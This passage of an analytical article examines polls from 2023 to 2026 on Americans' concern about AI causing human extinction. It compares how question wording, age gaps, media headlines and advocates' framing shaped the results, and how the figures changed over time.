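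The remaining difference could come from the list influencing people's judgment, from differences between the samples, or from timing. Public First finished its survey before the pause letter came out, while Rethink Priorities began its survey days after the CAIS statement came out and showed it to respondents.

Public First's write-up, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), mistakenly reports that 26% of people with an opinion put the risk at 10% or more. In the published tables, 26% is the share of all respondents, including those who answered "don't know".

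Public First also asked people who put the risk below 1% for their reasons. The most common, chosen by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilization. Another 39% said the idea sounded like science fiction, and 34% did not believe that AI could defeat human civilization. Only 9% doubted that anyone would develop advanced AI within a hundred years. Dupont and colleagues found these answers "not necessarily reassuring". The most common one is a weak reason for a low estimate, since the risk from AI could be smaller than that of nuclear war and still be large.

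### Older and younger respondents

Older people were more worried than younger people in Monmouth's poll, but less concerned in YouGov's. The pattern also changes with the question:

| Poll, 2023 | Method | Answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | Telephone | Worried about a threat to human existence | 46% (18–34) | 61% (55 and over) |
| Public First, March | Online | Risk of extinction at least 1 in 10 | 30% (18–24) | 17% (65 and over) |
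| YouGov, 7–11 April | Online | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 60% (under 30) | 30% (65 and over) |
| YouGov, June | Online | Agree with the CAIS statement | 49% (18–29) | 58% (65 and over) |

Monmouth's release states that concern "decreases with age", but its figures show an increase. The figures are probably right. Weighting them by each age group's share of the sample gives an average of 54.8%, which matches the overall result of 55%. If the figures for the youngest and oldest groups were swapped, the average would be 53.2%.

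Monmouth found a 15-point gap between its youngest and oldest groups, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 14 points, so chance may have exaggerated the gap. YouGov's gap was twice as large, and an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 people had shown a strong age effect in the same direction. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, older people were also less likely to think AI could cause extinction.

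However, all the surveys that found more fear among the young were online. Older people who join web panels may be more comfortable with technology than others their age, and so less afraid of AI. Quinnipiac, which also polled by telephone, reported that the youngest adults were the exception to the general view that AI is a danger.

The polling method can't be the whole explanation, because older people were also more likely to agree with the CAIS statement in YouGov's online poll. In that poll, 40% of people aged 65 and over said AI's effects on society were negative, compared with 27% of those under 30. Answers to Monmouth's question may have reflected this wider distrust of AI, particularly because it followed questions about lost jobs, cheating and armed drones.

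In YouGov's second April poll, 62% of adults under 30 were concerned about human extinction from any cause, compared with 29% of those 65 and over. The age gap in concern about AI was about as large, so much of it may have little to do with AI itself. YouGov also found that 63% of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Since young people use these tools more, this difference may partly reflect the age gap.

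### More good or more harm

The polls differed even more on whether AI would do more good than harm. In Monmouth's poll, 9% expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. Rethink Priorities estimated in April that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Sampling error is far too small to explain the 39-point gap in the share expecting more good.

Monmouth told respondents that people sometimes describe AI as computers "being able to think for themselves". It then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" such computers. The question dates from 1987, when another pollster, Cambridge Reports, found that 20% expected more good than harm. By 2023 many respondents had heard of ChatGPT, but Monmouth was still asking them to imagine a future thinking machine. Rethink Priorities left out the description of computers thinking for themselves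 and suggested that it might make people think of hostile or frightening AI.

Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm, so people with a slight leaning did not have to choose the middle. This can explain only part of the gap. Rethink Priorities' middle category was 27 points smaller than Monmouth's, and even if all 27 points had gone to "more good", Monmouth's 9% would have become 36%, well short of 48%.

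YouGov's June poll asked about AI's overall effects on society without mentioning machines that think for themselves. In that poll, 29% called the effects positive, 35% negative and 25% neither. The positive share was three times Monmouth's, which fits the idea that Monmouth's description put people off, but 19 points below Rethink Priorities' figure. Some of that 19-point difference may be because YouGov asked about effects in general rather than a balance of good and harm. Rethink Priorities' volunteers may also have been more favorable to AI than the public, even after weighting.

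## How advocates and skeptics used the results

The 61% in Reuters' poll agreed only that AI's effects could put humankind's future at risk, as Ipsos paraphrased the statement. Reuters described the danger in more extreme terms in its own story, and other outlets then did the same in their retellings.

### From a survey statement to a headline

Reuters left the word "could" out of its headline, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The story itself said both that 61% believed AI "could threaten" civilization and that 61% believed it "poses risks to humanity". These are different claims. Mass unemployment, for example, would be a risk to humanity in the ordinary sense of the words, but civilization could survive it.

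Business Insider reported that 61% of adults thought AI posed "an existential threat to humanity", a phrase that usually means extinction or something close to it. Ipsos did not mention extinction in its paraphrase.

TechSpot, a technology news site, reported one poll result as "over two-thirds (61%)", although 61% is less than two-thirds. Reuters had written in one sentence that more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's negative effects and that 61% thought it could threaten civilization, and TechSpot probably combined the two results. TechSpot also noted that it was unclear from the poll what kind of AI people felt threatened by. Ars Technica (2023), another technology site, said it had not seen the poll's methods or raw results.

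The magazine Reason cited the 61% and YouGov's "almost 70 percent" support for a pause as evidence that fear of AI was common among the public. But support for a pause is a poor measure of fear, since it fell from YouGov's first April poll to its second while concern about extinction held steady.

Something similar seems to have happened in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The same day, Common Dreams described what was probably the same result as fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), although someone can see a moderate risk without being afraid of it. Common Dreams paired the figure with a call by Senator Chris Van Hollen to "pump the brakes" on AI.

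### What advocates made of the numbers

Reuters asked Landon Klein, director of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter less than two months earlier, to comment on its poll. Klein compared the moment to the beginning of the nuclear era and welcomed "public perception that is consistent with the need to take action". The 61% of respondents who agreed that AI could put humankind's future at risk were weak support for Klein's point, because people can agree with that without favoring any particular action, and the polls that asked about a pause were better evidence.

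In April, writers on web forums about AI risk shared YouGov's 46% and 69% figures. Some objected to the wording of the pause question, while others hoped the results would make policymakers more interested in regulation.

Rethink Priorities was more cautious. It expected the public to be "broadly receptive" to well-designed regulation and to efforts to prevent a risky race between companies, but saw "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions. Elsey and Moss had tested support for regulation directly by asking whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. They estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no. Monmouth had asked a very similar question in January and found a narrower majority, 55% to 41%.

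The second prediction was more of an inference, since the survey had no question about anything stricter than a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people expected substantial good from AI as well as harm. It also said it was describing public opinion at the time, which events or campaigns could change.

Later results suggest that both predictions were reasonable, though they support the second less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked about the pace of AI, a substantial minority (30%) wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

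### Who had a stake

Rethink Priorities funded its own April poll and suggested that advocates might use the results, so it had a stake in them. Yet it published some of the least alarming figures of the spring, including the 4% who would name AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

In a July survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favors caution, 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, with almost no difference between the parties, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. In January, Monmouth found that 55% of people were *worried* about such a threat. The institute's interest need not explain the gap, because it is easier to agree that something could happen than to worry about it.

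The sponsors of the Monmouth, Quinnipiac, YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos polls were not campaigning for or against a pause, although news agencies and polling companies benefit from striking results. YouGov cited a Conjointly poll to support its 46% figure but did not say who had paid for that poll, so readers could not judge how independent the confirmation was.

### Benefits and present-day harms

Reuters also quoted two computer scientists who thought the public was overlooking AI's benefits. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford professor who founded the research laboratory Google X, called the concerns "very legitimate" but said the debate neglected the reasons for building AI, such as a better quality of life. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, said that uses such as drug discovery were less visible than ChatGPT and that Americans might not realize how much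 AI they already used.

YouGov's results do not fit the idea that people feared extinction because they knew too little about AI. In April 2023, it found that frequent users of AI tools were more concerned than people who never used them. Nanji reported a similar pattern from a late 2024 YouGov poll in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

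Thrun and Stoica had a better case on benefits. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans (YouGov, 2025). Regular users seem both more hopeful about AI in general and more concerned about extinction.

Other critics thought the public was worrying about the wrong dangers. Ars Technica contrasted the Reuters/Ipsos poll with the views of Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known critical paper on large language models. By Ars Technica's account, they believed AI could do real harm but thought the focus on an apocalypse was misguided, and they wanted more attention to transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

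Ars Technica attributed the public's fears partly to "negative scare messaging". The warnings that spring may have added to the worry but can't have created most of it, because most of Monmouth's respondents were already worried in January.

Later polls suggest that the public shares some of the critics' priorities. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

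Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reported that in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of respondents were worried about US rivals using AI to cause political chaos, and 71% about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. Fewer, 58%, thought AI could put humankind's future at risk, and 47% said AI was bad for humanity. At least 11% therefore saw a risk to humankind's future but did not say AI was bad for humanity.

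### How much people cared

People can worry about an issue when a pollster raises it but rarely think about it otherwise. Survey researchers call the attention an issue gets without prompting its salience. Elsey and Moss came closest to measuring salience in spring 2023, by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. They estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more.

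The question covered every kind of negative effect, so daily worry about extinction was presumably rarer still. In the same survey, worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting it to cause extinction. But Elsey and Moss had no comparable figures for other issues, and most people may not spend much of the day worrying about nuclear war either.

Elsey and Moss also estimated that 42% would pick nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 4% for AI. The 4% figure may understate concern about AI, because each respondent could pick only one cause. Someone who thought AI almost as dangerous as nuclear war would still have picked nuclear war. Only 8% picked a pandemic, though Americans probably still cared about pandemics three years after Covid-19 had shut down much of the world. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes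 in August 2025, 26% included a pandemic.

The other options on the list also affected the results. Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to pick climate change, and some seem to have picked AI instead. An estimated 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats.

In its second April poll, YouGov asked about each possible cause of human extinction separately, which avoids this problem. AI ranked fifth of nine, with 46% of people concerned about it. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, followed by pandemics at 53% and climate change at 52%. When YouGov asked how likely each cause was to end humanity, AI ranked seventh, ahead of only a global inability to have children and an alien invasion.

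Reuters ranked crime and the economy above AI as public concerns, citing the 82% of respondents who were worried about a recession and the 77% who supported more police funding. The police funding figure doesn't measure worry, since people can support more funding without being very worried about crime.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a June 2026 survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The survey found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

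Only about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably end humanity and ranked it among their top two political issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Because of rounding, the first figure could be as low as 4% or as high as 11%. Even so, people who expected extinction were not much more likely than others to treat AI as a leading political issue.

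"Don't care" is still too strong, since a voter could rank AI third and care about it. Jain argued that the danger remains theoretical for people until it affects their lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compared this with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

### Why some people rejected the CAIS statement

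Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up survey that asked a new sample about the CAIS statement and had respondents explain their answers in their own words. About 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted their comments by theme, and a comment could count under more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
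| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The results partly support the low-salience argument, since the most common objection was that other problems deserved more attention. Many respondents who objected on these grounds mentioned climate change, and younger respondents raised the objection more often than older ones. But the CAIS statement made this objection more likely by comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war might still support efforts to make it safer.

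Outright disbelief in extinction was less common, appearing in 23.4% of the comments from the 31% of respondents who disagreed, or about 7% of the whole sample. The true share of disbelievers was probably higher, because people writing a sentence or two don't list every reason.

In Public First's survey, 39% of those who put the risk below 1% picked science fiction from a list of reasons. Only 2.9% of those who rejected the CAIS statement mentioned science fiction unprompted. The two groups were not the same, but choosing a reason from a list is clearly easier than thinking of one, so the gap gives some idea of how much unprompted answers can leave out.

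Based on respondents' comments, Rethink Priorities suggested that advocates might put some people off by comparing AI to nuclear war. It also suggested that they might need to explain why preparations should start before AI becomes dangerous, since many respondents seemed to assume that a threat that did not exist yet needed no attention.

### Whether the answers lasted

Some forum commenters dismissed YouGov's 46% figure as non-attitudes. They argued that such answers are easy to sway and don't affect how people vote. Others replied that the result at least showed how people might react if AI became a bigger issue.

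Getting the same total twice does not settle this. If everyone answered by flipping a coin, about half would be "concerned" in every poll. A better test is to ask the same people again and see how many change their answers, but these polls used separate samples. Changes over time are more informative, because purely random answers should not drift up or down. YouGov asked its question about AI ending the human race several times:

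| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not stated | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

The drop to 43% in YouGov's November 2023 poll could be mostly chance, but the fall to 36% a year later could not, because chance would account for only 3 or 4 points of the total 10-point decline. The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 is only slightly larger than chance could produce, although other answers moved in the same direction. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 47%.

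In 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern on the same question had risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. One forum commenter had guessed in 2023 that AI risk would eventually become a liberal issue. A separate YouGov survey, which asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI, found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned.

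Random answers would not produce a 19-point rise on one side of politics, so the evidence counts against the claim that the answers were meaningless. They may still have been easy to sway. People with no firm view may have adopted that of their political allies without thinking the question through, and if many did, the same kind of split would result.

General unease about AI was steadier than concern about extinction. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026. The fall in YouGov's extinction figure in 2024 therefore probably did not reflect a more favorable view of AI overall.

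Ipsos' results also changed little between May 2023 and August 2025. The share who agreed that AI could risk humankind's future went from 61% to 58%, and the share who disagreed went from 22% to 20%. Among people who took a side, agreement was 73% in the first poll and 74% in the second. In both polls, 67% expected consequences beyond human control.

Ipsos drew its 2023 respondents from opt-in sources, whereas its *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) used a panel recruited by random selection. This switch could hide a small shift in opinion, but the similar results suggest that the 61% in 2023 was not just a product of who joins opt-in panels.

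Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were worried about the increased use of AI in June 2026, up from 68% in 2023. The change of panel may account for some of this rise. The same poll found that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their household. In 2023, however, Trump voters were more likely than Biden voters to see AI as a threat to humankind.

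Quinnipiac also found 73% in September 2026, but it asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This result cannot be compared with Quinnipiac's 54% from May 2023, when respondents had to choose between danger and benefit. Monmouth's January 2023 question, which produced 55%, is closer in wording, and the 18-point gap suggests that worry has grown. The size of the increase is uncertain because the wording still differs and Quinnipiac's 2026 poll followed a round of warnings about rogue AI agents.
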